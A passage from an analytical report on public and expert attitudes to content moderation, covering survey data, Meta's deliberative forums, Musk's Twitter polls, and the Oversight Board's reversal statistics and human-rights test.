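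| Measure | Misleading content: support / oppose | Offensive content: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Inform users | 84% / 10% | 85% / 8% |
| Reduce its audience | 64% / 22% | 54% / 32% |
| Remove it from results | 58% / 30% | 43% / 41% |

(The paper's discussion section gives lower figures for informing users, 74% and 77%, and doesn't explain why. Labels are the most popular measure either way.)

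People could support several measures at once, so the 58% who backed removing misleading results didn't necessarily prefer removal to a label. Because 84% backed labels and the two shares add up to 142%, at least 42% of respondents must have backed both. If the survey had made those people choose, support for removal or for labels might have been much lower.

The contrast with the news articles is harder to attribute to the response options, because raters there could also support more than one action. Even if every rating in favor of removal had gone to the 90 or so articles that journalists considered seriously misleading, average support for removing those articles would have been around 50% at most. In the search survey, which gave no examples, support for removal was 58%. Urman and colleagues deliberately left "misleading" and "offensive" undefined, so each person could think of whatever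 they found most objectionable. Raters in the other study judged a particular article, which might turn out to be satire or mostly true.

Support for labels was almost the same for misleading and offensive content, but support for removal was 15 points lower for offensive content. This fits the idea that people readily accept mild measures and reserve stronger ones for content they consider false. The search survey can't show how much the severity of the offense would matter, since a swear word and a call to violence could both count as offensive.

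Support also varied with people's opinions of search engines. People who trusted search results were more likely to support informing users, but no more likely to support removal. People who believed that search engines were free of undue political and business influence were more likely to support reducing or removing content, but their support for informing users did not differ significantly. Urman and colleagues suggest that even people who trust a search engine may accept the more drastic measures only if they also think it is independent enough to decide fairly. An independent reviewer might therefore make removal more acceptable, though the survey shows only a correlation.

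These respondents wanted search engines to intervene more than they already did. According to Urman and colleagues, search engines that removed results did so mostly when the content was illegal, and none of the six most popular ones appeared to label offensive content. A search engine that adopted the majority view would have started labeling offensive sites and removing misleading ones. On Twitter, by contrast, following the majority in the Pradel study would have meant leaving up threats that the rules prohibited. Respondents in both surveys favored milder measures over removal, but search engines started with looser rules than social media companies did.

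### Letting each user choose

Platforms can also leave the decision to individual users. With a personal moderation setting, a user can hide posts that contain certain words, or reduce the amount of "toxic" content in their feed, without changing what others see.

*Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a representative survey of 983 US internet users in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting to the platform's default for handling hate speech. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 3 percentage points, so we can't be sure this is a majority, but the result suggests that about half of users would rather not have one rule for everybody.

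People who prefer to choose their own moderation settings may still want lenient ones. Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 24 social media users, who tried word filters, on-off switches and sliders on a simulated feed. Many didn't want to filter much, because they were afraid of missing relevant posts or wanted to hear other people out even when the content might offend them. Others found the controls unclear. For example, the content labeled "toxic" on one slider might include a joke between friends. People wanted to see examples of what they would be hiding.

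Some users also resent having to filter abuse themselves. In 2021, Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool that gave players a separate slider for each category of abuse in video game voice chat, including misogyny. One player, a trans woman, welcomed the chance to silence abuse without muting people one by one. Critics thought it was absurd to offer racism as an adjustable setting, and asked why the person hearing the abuse should have to filter it. Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees also thought that platforms and lawmakers still had some of the responsibility.

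Replacing a platform-wide ban with personal settings would be permissive, because posts that used to come down would stay up for anyone who wanted to read them. Adding the settings on top of the ban would leave the rule unchanged. The 52.4% figure shows that people prefer a setting to the default, but not which kinds of hate speech they had in mind. That matters because a filter works much better against insults than against threats. Someone who hides a threat doesn't have to read it, but the person who wrote it, or anyone else who saw it, can still carry it out.

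### Has public opinion changed?

The best U.S. survey question that has been repeated over time is Pew's, which is about false information. Support for restricting it fell modestly between 2023 and 2025, but opinion on abuse may not have changed in the same way.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, promising much freer speech. Two weeks later, Pradel and colleagues repeated their experiment on abuse aimed at LGBTQ people, using 1,200 new respondents, and their conclusions didn't change. This is limited evidence that the news alone didn't turn many people for or against moderation, but two weeks is too short to rule out a slower shift.

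*People Are In Favor Of Social Media Moderation*, a blog post, reports on a ten-country survey by the Technical University of Munich and the University of Oxford. Most people across the countries surveyed, even in the United States, wanted platforms to restrict harmful content such as threats and defamation. Many also thought that hate and intolerance had become an unavoidable part of online discussion. These views are compatible, because people can expect some abuse to remain and still want platforms to act on it.

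The survey's American result also fits the Pradel experiment better than it might seem. In that experiment, 54% of respondents wanted the platform to take some action against threats, but only about half of those people chose removal or suspension. In both studies, most people wanted threats restricted, but that finding gives a platform little guidance on whether to delete them.

The Munzert and Pradel studies can't show whether support for removal changed over time, because they didn't ask the same question. In 2019, about half of respondents supported removing a threat to punch people in the face, compared with less than 15% in 2022. But the targets were women in 2019 and billionaires and a Christian driver in 2022, and respondents in 2022 could choose a warning label instead.

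## Do deliberating citizens, voters and experts judge speech differently from survey respondents?

In 2022, Meta gave some of its users several days to learn about and discuss a problem before they voted on what Meta should do. Later that year, Elon Musk put two decisions about Twitter accounts to a simple online vote. Meta's users mostly asked for mild new restrictions, while Twitter voters chose to let suspended users return, but the two groups were answering very different questions.

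### Meta's climate assemblies

Meta ran its first experiment from February to April 2022 with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a policy consultancy. Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* reports 257 participants from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. They had to decide what Meta should do about climate posts that might mislead people but contained no false claim for fact-checkers to debunk. For example, someone might express distrust of climate scientists or doubt that a proposed solution would work.

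Over three days, experts briefed the participants on climate misinformation, freedom of expression and Meta's current policies. The participants talked in small groups and plenary sessions, then voted on four options, which BIT lists:

- inform users, for example with a warning or a label that gives an authoritative fact;
- reduce the spread of the posts, for example by ranking them lower;
- prohibit them;
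- do nothing.

Informing users was the most popular option in all five countries. Participants generally opposed reducing the spread of the posts because they thought it would limit discussion of climate change. Americans disagreed most about which option was worst, with some strongly opposed to doing nothing and others to prohibition.

In an earlier post, BIT said that participants wanted Meta to "curb the spread" of such content, which sounds like support for the second option. The later account is more specific and probably more reliable. Neither post includes vote shares or participants' initial views, so we can't tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

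On reducing spread, the assemblies look more protective of speech than respondents in the search engine survey, most of whom supported it for misleading websites. But those respondents were free to imagine blatant lies, whereas the assemblies were dealing with posts that fact-checkers couldn't call false. (Some participants struggled to keep that distinction in mind, according to BIT.)

The assemblies' advice was slightly restrictive, since it would have added labels to posts that Meta used to leave alone. It isn't clear that Meta followed it. When BIT asked how the company would use the results, Meta's answer included its work with climate communication researchers, a tool for adding trusted links to comments, and a webpage about its policy. These give users more information, but they don't change what Meta does with a misleading post. Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*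 reported that Meta at first would say only that the groups had reached a similar consensus, not what they had decided.

### Bullying in virtual reality

Meta's next forum, in December 2022, was far larger and addressed bullying and harassment in virtual reality spaces created by users. Meta reports a sample of 6,488 people from 32 countries, while Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which directed the deliberation, reports more than 6,300.

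Survey firms recruited participants to represent the world's social media users, with the main exception of China. Participants filled in a questionnaire, then spent a weekend discussing 56 proposals in small video groups, with arguments for and against each proposal in front of them. Software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet members to talk. The groups also sent questions to panels of experts who disagreed with each other. At the end, everyone filled in the questionnaire again.

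Much of the discussion was about members-only spaces, because people choose to join them and may not want the company watching. The proposals below, except the one on video, concern spaces where bullying or harassment happens repeatedly.

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify users when they enter | 76% | 85% | +9 |
| Make creators take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% | +11 |
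| Give the platform access to video from the space | 59% | 71% | +12 |
| Take some action against creators | 57% | 67% | +10 |
| Make the space less visible | 53% | 63% | +10 |
| Stop creators making money from it | 49% | 54% | +5 |
| Stop creators inviting more people | 43% | 49% | +6 |
| Stop creators opening more such spaces | 38% | 45% | +7 |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% | +4 |

Support for every proposal in the table rose over the weekend, so participants ended up wanting more restriction. This fits the Munzert experiment, in which people became more inclined to delete hateful posts as they judged more of them. But support rose by 9 to 12 points for the five milder measures and by only 4 to 7 for the four harsher ones. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the participants as not punitive, which is mostly fair, though a narrow majority wanted to stop creators making money.

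The discussion doesn't explain this restraint, since only 39% supported removal before it began. The questionnaire offered the milder options from the start, much as some of the surveys offered labels, and people preferred them both before and after the weekend. If deliberation had any effect, it made people slightly more willing to support removal.

The shifts in opinion were also smaller than the percentages suggest. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10, and the average rating for giving platforms access to video rose only from 6.8 to 7.3. A small change in many people's ratings can move a lot of them from neutral to in favor. The researchers also had a control group of similar size fill in the same questionnaires without deliberating, since people may change their answers just because they have thought about a question before. The table covers only the deliberators, so it doesn't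 show how much of the change came from the discussion.

Removing a space is also quite different from removing a post, because it takes a meeting place away from everyone who uses it, including the victims. A participant who voted against removing a space could still have wanted Meta to delete every abusive message.

Each proposal in the table would have added a restriction or some oversight, so participants could reject it but couldn't use it to ask for looser rules than Meta already had. Meta hadn't promised to adopt the proposals they endorsed, but in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) it did promise to publish the results with a response and an explanation of any action it took. Meta has since used the same format for questions about AI chatbots, as Broxmeyer explains in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*.

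### Musk's Twitter polls

Musk asked for much less of people's time. On November 18, 2022, he posted a poll on whether to restore the account of Donald Trump, whom Twitter had banned after the attack on the US Capitol. The poll closed the next day with 51.8% in favor. Musk restored the account and wrote "Vox populi, vox dei", roughly "the voice of the people is the voice of God", according to DW's *Donald Trump's account on Twitter reappears*.

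On November 23, Musk asked whether Twitter should offer "a general amnesty to suspended accounts", except those that had broken the law or sent egregious spam. Fortune (2022) reported that 72% of almost 3 million voters had said yes while voting was still open. In the final count, nearly three quarters of the votes were in favor, and Musk announced that the amnesty would begin the following week (Banares, 2022).

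Musk had earlier promised a more careful procedure. He said he would reinstate nobody until a moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" had met, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk reinstates Donald Trump's Twitter account*.

Musk's poll on Trump's account drew more than 15 million votes. The Jakarta Post's *Trump Twitter account reappears after Musk poll* (2022) puts Twitter's daily users at 237 million, so turnout was about 6%. When Fortune reported on the amnesty poll, its turnout was little more than 1%.

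The people who voted on Trump were those who saw Musk's post, as his own followers were especially likely to, and cared enough to answer. Someone with several accounts could vote several times, while suspended users couldn't vote from their suspended accounts. A random sample of users of the same size would have had a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points, but that figure doesn't apply here because the voters selected themselves.

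We can work out how much this might matter. Suppose that a share *p* of all users wanted Trump back, and that they were *k* times as likely to vote as users who didn't. Then:

share of votes in favor = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If both sides were equally likely to vote, *k* is 1 and the poll is accurate. If supporters were one and a half times as likely to vote, a result of 51.8% would mean that only about 42% of users wanted Trump back. If opponents were one and a half times as likely to vote, the true figure would be about 62%. So we can't tell from the poll which side had the majority. The amnesty result is more reliable, because supporters would have to be more than two and a half times as likely to vote for the true figure to fall below half, but with so few people voting, even that is possible.

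The questions would have been flawed even with a perfect sample. Twitter had already suspended these accounts, so either poll could only loosen its practice or leave it unchanged. Voters on the amnesty also had to give one answer for everybody, whether a user had told one bad joke or harassed someone for months.

A representative sample might have been fairly lenient as well, since the Kozyreva experiment found a majority for suspending accounts only over Holocaust denial.

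### Would experts protect more speech than the public?

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether leaders tolerate unpopular speech more than ordinary citizens do. Samuel Stouffer started the debate with *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties* (1955). He asked Americans whether they would let communists, atheists and other unpopular people give a speech in their town, teach in a college, or have a book in the public library. He put the same questions to community leaders, such as mayors, school board presidents and chairs of local party organizations, and found them more tolerant than the public. He also found that more educated people were more tolerant, a result that Bobo and Licari (1989) treat as central to the later research.

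In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, to compare their views on general principles with their views on specific cases. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with general statements such as "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions." Prothro and Grigg then presented ten specific statements, including that a communist should be free to give a speech in the city in favor of communism and that an opponent of religion should be free to speak against the churches.

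None of the ten statements produced 90% agreement. On both speeches, opinion in each city was closer to an even split than to unanimity, and in Tallahassee a majority would have stopped the communist from speaking. Voters with more education were more consistent, but even in Ann Arbor, 90% or more of them agreed on only three of the ten.

Similarly, most people in the Kozyreva experiment who put free expression first in the abstract still chose to remove Holocaust denial. This suggests one reason an expert body might protect more speech than the public would. Its members publish their reasons, so readers can compare their decision about a speaker they despise with their decision in the previous case. Survey respondents can judge each speaker separately and never have to reconcile their answers. But Prothro and Grigg compared voters only with other voters, so their results don't show that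 experts would do better. In *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, Femia (1979) also disputes the soundness of their study.

In 1972, Robert Jackman reported that leaders were no more tolerant than other people once he took account of education and other differences between them. Peter, Williams and Johnson (1977), in *Comments on Jackman's “Political Elites, Mass Publics, and Support for Democratic Principles”*, found an error in his analysis. After correcting it, they concluded that leaders were more tolerant even after such adjustments.

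Jackman asked whether being a leader itself makes people tolerant. That dispute matters less for predicting what an expert panel would do, because the panel's members will nearly always be highly educated. Even if education explained the whole gap, we would still expect them to be more tolerant than a random sample of the public.

It would matter more if educated people only *seemed* tolerant. Bobo and Licari cite Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus (1982) among the research that questioned whether education makes people more tolerant. Stouffer's unpopular speakers were mostly on the left, and letting a communist speak doesn't show much tolerance if you don't much mind communists. A fairer test is to ask each person about the group they dislike most. On this view, a panelist who defended communists in the 1950s might have been much less tolerant of a racist, and a panelist today might be strict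 about false claims against vaccines.

Even if experts and the public do differ on average, that difference might not predict how a particular expert panel would rule. In *The Fallacy of Democratic Elitism*, Sniderman, Fletcher and colleagues (1991) used large surveys in Canada and the United States to show that competing groups of leaders differed from each other more than leaders differed from citizens. A company that filled its panel with free speech lawyers might get quite different rulings from one that chose specialists in online harassment, even if the panels were equally distinguished.

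The average gap seems to have survived these objections reasonably well. *Use My Words against Me* quotes Peffley and Rohrschneider's 2007 judgment that political elites are "clearly more democratic than ordinary publics". But Stouffer asked whether a community should let people speak, teach or be read at all. Someone can defend a communist's right to speak in the town hall and still think a private company should take down his posts.

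People also don't always act on the intolerance they express to interviewers. In Tallahassee, 42% of Prothro and Grigg's respondents said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for the office a few months earlier, and white residents had not tried to stop him. A platform that turned survey answers into rules would enforce opinions that many respondents would not act on themselves.

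### Do people accept decisions by experts?

If experts do protect speech that most people would remove, they will need the public to accept some rulings it dislikes. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested whether Americans see experts as more legitimate moderators than their fellow users.

Ninety-three US Facebook users each saw four moderation decisions about real posts, nearly all chosen because people disagreed strongly about them. The computer randomly chose whether each post had supposedly stayed up or come down, and varied who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a "digital jury" of users. Participants rated five statements about each decision, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it, for a total score between 5 and 25. They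 learned only afterwards that the decisions weren't real.

Expert panels scored about 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. They scored 1 point higher than contractors, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Pan and colleagues had expected juries to beat experts, partly because people surveyed about courts tend to prefer juries to judges.

Participants also compared the four directly at the end:

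| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Digital jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

This sample is small and more educated than the US population, which may have raised the experts' scores. The descriptions of each process were deliberately short, so respondents knew almost nothing about the jury. They might have scored it higher if they had been told that its members spent a weekend with briefing papers and expert witnesses, as Meta's participants did.

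Who made the decision mattered less than whether participants agreed with it. Each additional unit of agreement with the outcome raised the score by 1.9 points, slightly more than the expert panel's advantage over the jury. Pan and colleagues also found that when participants disliked a decision, their ratings fell about as much for experts as for anyone else.

An expert panel that restored posts against the wishes of most users would therefore probably lose much of its advantage with those users. The experiment does not show whether giving good reasons would help, because participants saw at most the category of rule a post had broken, not a full explanation like the Oversight Board's.

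## How often has Meta's Oversight Board restored speech, and what do its reversal figures show?

The Oversight Board overturns Meta's decision in most of the cases it decides, sometimes restoring a post and sometimes removing one. But it decides very few of the disputes it receives, so its reversal rate depends heavily on which ones it picks.

### From appeal to ruling

In 2024 the Board received 558,235 cases, 33% more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*. That is about one decision for every 8,600 cases. The pace in 2025 seems to have been similar, since the case numbers for that year in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* run to at least 60. (One decision can cover several cases, so 60 cases would mean somewhat fewer than 60 decisions.)

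Nearly all of these disputes come from users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process. The Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 transparency report* (2023) counts 142,759 appeals from January to March of that year, of which 87% asked the Board to restore the user's own post and 13% asked it to remove somebody else's. This isn't surprising, because people whose posts are removed have an obvious grievance, while people who report a stranger's post may have forgotten about it a week later. When the Board opened in October 2020, users could appeal only against removals, and they couldn't appeal against posts that Meta had left up until April 2021.

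The Board's staff draw up a longlist of appeals. A committee of Board members then votes on a shortlist, and Meta's lawyers check that the law allows the Board to hear each case. The committee makes its final selection. A panel that includes at least one member from the region concerned then decides whether Meta followed its own policies, its values and its human rights responsibilities. Meta has seven days to carry out the ruling. The Board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing a case, though the four decisions it published in early 2023 took 140 days on average. It can decide urgent cases within 30 days.

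Meta can also refer cases to the Board. It referred eight in the first quarter of 2023, and it had left the post up in seven of them.

The mix of cases changes a lot along the way:

| January–March 2023 | Takedowns | Leave-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from users | about 124,200 | about 18,600 |
| Appeals on the longlist | 16 | 31 |
| Cases selected, including Meta's referrals | 1 | 3 |

Takedowns made up 87% of the appeals but only about a third of the longlist, so an appeal against a leave-up was roughly 13 times as likely to be longlisted as an appeal against a takedown. This ratio is approximate because some longlisted appeals may have arrived in an earlier quarter. One of the three leave-ups the committee selected was a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents. The Board ordered Meta to remove it that June.

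The committee also changes the mix of topics and regions. In 2024, 22% of appeals to restore posts involved the bullying and harassment rule, more than any other rule. But *Platform Oversight in Practice* (Chala, 2026), a study of 147 Board decisions, found only three about bullying. Hate speech, dangerous organizations, and violence and incitement accounted for about 70% of the decisions that had a labeled rule. The United States and Canada produced a third of the appeals in 2024, while North America accounted for 16% of the decisions in the study. Sub-Saharan Africa produced 3% of the appeals and 12% of the decisions.

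The cases the Board chooses don't show what a typical dispute looks like. It can decide only a few dozen cases a year, so it should probably choose disputes that matter to many people, and in 2024 it looked for cases about elections.

### When Meta changes its mind

Once the committee has shortlisted a case, Meta usually looks at the post again. In the first quarter of 2023, it did this for 27 cases and concluded that it had been wrong about 17 (63%). It restored eight posts and removed nine.

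That figure reflects badly on Meta because users must go through its internal appeals before they can reach the Board, so Meta had already had a chance to catch these mistakes. The Board said the share was similar in 2022 and raised questions about the accuracy of Meta's moderation and appeals. But it also noted that the sample was small and that it deliberately seeks out difficult cases. Meta's error rate on ordinary posts could be far lower.

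After Meta admits an error, the Board can still give the case a full review or issue a summary decision, a type of short ruling it introduced in 2023 for such cases. One summary decision from late 2025 concerned two posts Meta had removed, which reported on a speech by Kenya's interior minister about protesters. Meta restored both posts after the Board brought the appeals to its attention. The Board's contribution was to select the appeals, since it had no remaining disagreement with Meta to settle.

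The Board issued 65 decisions in 2024. Of these, 32 were standard decisions, which involve a full review and recommendations. Another 31 were summary decisions, and two were expedited. Almost every summary decision counts as a reversal, because Meta has already conceded that its original decision was wrong. So the Board's reversal rate for 2024 would have been close to half even if it had agreed with Meta in every standard and expedited decision.

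### How often does the Board reverse Meta?

Chala collected the decisions that the Board published on its website between 2020 and 2025. The pages often list several related cases together, so Chala merged 71 duplicate entries, leaving 147 distinct decisions. The Board counts more than 200 published decisions, so this set covers most of its output.

Of the 147 decisions, 61 were summary decisions and 86 were full reviews. The Board clearly overturned or upheld Meta's action in only 72 of the full reviews. Chala reports separate overturn rates for English-language cases (64%) and other cases (73%), but no overall rate. Both percentages, and Chala's statistical test of the difference between them, are consistent with 25 reversals in 39 English-language cases and 24 in 33 others, which would total 49 reversals in 72 cases.

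| Decisions with a clear outcome | Reversals | Total | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 49 | 72 | 68% |
| Summary decisions | 60 | 61 | 98% |
| Both | 109 | 133 | 82% |

The 68% figure is a better measure than 82% of how often the Board disagrees with Meta, but it is probably still too high. Meta may already have admitted a mistake in some of the cases that went to full review, and a simple count of outcomes includes those cases.

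The difference between 64% and 73% is small enough to be chance, and Chala had to treat 75 decisions as English because their language was unclear. But language does seem to be related to the type of decision, since about half of the English-language cases ended in summary decisions, compared with 28% of the others. With summary decisions included, the overall reversal rate is slightly higher for English-language cases, even though the Board reversed a smaller share of them on full review. The order changes only because a larger share of the English-language cases were easy reversals.

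### How many reversals restored speech?

Chala counts how often the Board overturned Meta, but not how often that restored a post. The Board's 2024 annual report lists the number of decisions of each type without their outcomes, and its five-year retrospective gives examples of restored and removed posts but no totals. So none of these sources shows how the 82% divides into restorations and removals.

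Two small sets of decisions do show the direction, and they point opposite ways.

Between January and March 2023, the Board decided four cases. It reversed Meta's takedowns in three, one involving the Iranian protest slogan and two involving Instagram posts in a case about gender identity and nudity. In the fourth, which concerned pharmaceuticals in Sri Lanka, it upheld Meta's decision to leave the content up, so all four decisions protected speech.

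On April 23, 2025, the Board published decisions on 11 cases, on subjects including immigration, apartheid, drag performances and riots in the United Kingdom. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, reported that the Board had reversed Meta's decision to leave a post up in six of them. The group disapproved of those rulings, but its count is easy to check against the decisions, so its politics matter less here. The Board also agreed with Meta that criticism of transgender people's use of bathrooms could stay up, so at most four of the 11 cases can have restored speech.

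Part of the contrast could come from a change in Meta's rules. In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful conduct in the name of free expression. If the Board's standard stayed the same, it should then reverse fewer removals and more decisions to leave posts up. But the change can't explain all the cases, because the British riots took place in the summer of 2024, and Meta probably judged the posts supporting them under its old rules. The cases were also far from a random sample of the Board's work, since many concerned the same few rules. The Washington Examiner covered the new rulings in *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*, along with the Board's call for Meta to examine how its January changes affected human rights.

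More recent decisions go in both directions. According to the Oversight Board's decision list, in 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a British politician that contained hate speech against refugees. That year it also ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman, and it issued a summary decision about two graphic videos from Iran that users had posted to raise awareness and Meta had taken down.

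The balance may soon shift again, even if the Board's views don't change. In 2026 the Oversight Board began a pilot in which it reviews Meta's decisions to remove or restrict accounts. If most of these cases come from users who have lost their accounts, nearly every reversal will restore an account.

### How the mix of cases changes the totals

A hypothetical body reviews 100 of Meta's decisions, 75 takedowns and 25 leave-ups, and reverses 80% of each. The first row below shows the result, and the second shows the result with 25 takedowns and 75 leave-ups.

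| Cases reviewed | Posts restored | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 75 takedowns and 25 leave-ups | 60 | 20 |
| 25 takedowns and 75 leave-ups | 20 | 60 |

With the first mix of cases, the body restores three posts for every one it removes, and with the second the ratio is reversed. A change in the mix of cases can cause this even if the platform's rules stay the same.

The real Board's selection committee changes the mix of cases a lot. Although 87% of appeals ask for restoration, two thirds of the longlist in early 2023 consisted of leave-ups. We therefore can't infer from the appeals that the Board hears mostly takedowns, or dismiss a large number of restorations as inevitable. To interpret its restorations, we need to know how many takedowns and leave-ups it decided.

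One way to account for the mix of cases is to compare the reversal rates for takedowns and leave-ups. If the Board reversed, for example, 90% of the takedowns it reviewed and 40% of the leave-ups, the mix could not explain the difference. That difference could suggest, but would not prove, that the Board favors speech.

### Why separate rates would not settle it

Court statistics have the same problem. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein concluded that the share of trials that plaintiffs win may reveal very little about the law.

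Their argument starts from the cost of a trial. If both sides can see who would win, they can usually save money by settling. They go to trial mainly when they disagree about who would win, which tends to happen when the facts are close to the line the court draws. If the court moves that line in the plaintiffs' favor, defendants will settle the cases they now expect to lose, and a different set of close cases will go to trial. Under some simplifying assumptions, such as both sides having the same amount at stake, plaintiffs will win about half of their trials both before and after the change, even though the law now favors them much more.

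This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases a body decides are not a random sample of all cases. Something similar could happen with content moderation. Suppose every post is scored from 0 to 100 by how harmful it is. A lenient board leaves up posts that score below 70, and a strict board only those below 40. Meta studies the rulings of whichever board it has, tries to follow them, and corrects its obvious mistakes before the board rules.

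The cases left for each board are those within about five points of its line, where Meta's reviewers are more or less guessing. The reviewers remove half of these posts and leave up the other half, and about half of each group of decisions is wrong. Both boards therefore reverse 50% of the takedowns and 50% of the leave-ups they review, even though a post that scores 55 stays up under the lenient board and comes down under the strict one.

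The statistics would be more useful if Meta ignored the boards and kept its own line at 55. The lenient board would then reverse only takedowns, of posts that score between 55 and 70, and the strict board would reverse only leave-ups, of posts that score between 40 and 55. So reversals best show the direction of a board's influence when the company hasn't yet adapted to it. A board that has already persuaded the company to loosen its rules may have few takedowns left to reverse.

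Courts are an imperfect comparison because appeals to the Board are free for users, Meta pays no damages when it loses, and a committee chooses the cases instead of the two parties, so there is no particular reason to expect a reversal rate of 50%. The 68% rate on full review doesn't show that the Board is biased against Meta, because the committee may be good at spotting likely mistakes. The same caution applies to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which counts more than 1,500 decisions on social media disputes, over three quarters of them against the platform.

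The committee could also create a gap between the two rates by choosing takedowns and leave-ups for different reasons. It had about 124,200 takedowns to choose from in early 2023 and put only 16 on the longlist. If it picked those 16 because they looked like serious mistakes, but picked leave-ups because they raised hard policy questions, even a neutral panel would reverse a larger share of the takedowns.

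Random selection would remove this problem. The Board could randomly choose a few hundred appeals of each kind, decide them quickly, and publish the results. These would show how often the Board disagrees with Meta in each direction when no committee has chosen the cases, although they wouldn't represent everything on Facebook because they would only include disputes that somebody cared enough to appeal. The Board would also have to spend a lot of effort on posts that matter to almost nobody but their authors, which is presumably why it prefers to choose its cases.

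### Did the Board's new norms expand speech?

David Inserra took a different approach in a working paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He read the rulings in over 100 cases and assessed how each affected Meta's rules. His summary of the results separates cases in which the Board corrected a mistake from cases in which it set a norm for Meta's policies.

Inserra found that the Board had corrected errors in dozens of cases, mostly by restoring speech. In the norm-setting cases, about 60% of decisions expanded expression and 40% restricted it. The Board therefore favored speech more clearly when correcting Meta's mistakes than when shaping its rules.

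When Meta breaks its own rule by removing a harmless post, the Board can restore the post without loosening the rule. A reviewer with quite strict views might do the same. A norm-setting decision is better evidence of what the Board would allow if it had more control over the rules.

A split of 60% to 40% would make the Board mildly permissive if every norm-setting decision had the same effect, but Inserra says the restrictive decisions were generally more forceful and set more far-reaching precedents. He may therefore believe the overall effect was restrictive. But some of the permissive changes were also very large. One concerned the word "shaheed", which had accounted for more takedowns under Meta's rules than any other single word or phrase.

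Inserra found that, in cases the Board took, speech he classed as left-wing stayed up 90% of the time, compared with 41% for speech he classed as right-wing.

These figures could reflect political bias, but they could also arise without it. Suppose the Board removed every post that attacked people for their ethnicity, religion or sexuality and left everything else up. If 10% of the left-wing cases and 60% of the right-wing cases contained such an attack, the Board would leave up 90% of the left-wing speech and 40% of the right-wing speech, almost exactly what Inserra found. The gap could also come from case selection, if the committee chose left-wing posts that Meta had wrongly removed and right-wing posts that it had wrongly left up.

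Inserra might reply that this explanation assumes too much. People on the left and right disagree about what counts as an attack on a group, such as in arguments about immigration or gender identity. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still put most of its burden on one side. That is a reasonable concern about the rule, but it is not the same as accusing the Board of treating similar posts differently because of their politics.

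The summary omits how Inserra decided which speech was left-wing or right-wing, how many cases fell into each group, and whether anyone else classified them independently. Many of the Board's cases, such as those about an Iranian protest slogan and Kenyan politics, would be hard to place on the American left or right. If the groups were small, a few doubtful classifications could change the percentages a lot. People could also disagree about whether a ruling "expanded expression" if it allows a type of post but requires a warning label.

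Inserra spent four years on Meta's content policy teams, according to his Cato Institute staff profile, *David Inserra*. He helped write and enforce the Community Standards, including the rules on hate speech, and supported the Oversight Board. This experience gives him a good understanding of what each ruling changed, and it also means that he was assessing a body that reviewed his former team's work. He says that he originally expected the Board to challenge norms that restricted political speech and that his findings disappointed him. But before the working paper came out, he had already written in a Cato Institute commentary that the Board had fallen short of its goal of protecting free expression.

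None of this shows that his classifications are wrong. Other researchers could test them by classifying the same posts without knowing how the Board had ruled, then comparing left-wing and right-wing posts of similar severity. They could start with the Board's cases about abortion in the United States, because Meta had mistakenly removed posts from both sides of the debate and the Board criticized both sets of removals.

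## On what grounds does the Oversight Board protect or restrict speech?

Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), the Board exists to protect free expression by making independent decisions about important posts and advising Meta on its rules. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) repeat this purpose almost word for word. The charter also provides for balancing speech against safety, privacy and dignity when they conflict. But it requires members to pay particular attention to the effects of removing content, and it has no matching instruction about content that Meta leaves up.

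The Board has ordered Meta to take down posts that Meta's staff had examined and decided to keep, even though its brief should make it lean toward speech. It used the same test in those cases as in the ones where it protected speech.

### The three-part test

To judge whether Meta has met its human rights responsibilities, the Board borrows Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds states. A state may limit speech only if the limit passes three steps:

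- *Legality.* The rule must be public, and clear enough that people know what it forbids and enforcers can't simply do as they like.
- *Legitimate aim.* The rule must serve a purpose that the treaty recognizes, such as public order or the rights of others.
- *Necessity and proportionality.* The limit must be able to achieve that purpose, must be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and must not be excessive for the interest it protects.

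Meta isn't a state, but in 2021 it committed to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework for companies. The Board treats that commitment as grounds for asking Meta the same questions.

The test puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict speech. It doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be, so for posts that might incite violence the Board also uses six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document on incitement to hatred. The factors are the context, the speaker's status, the intent, the content and form of the speech, how far it spreads, and how likely and imminent the harm is.

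### An Iranian slogan, step by step

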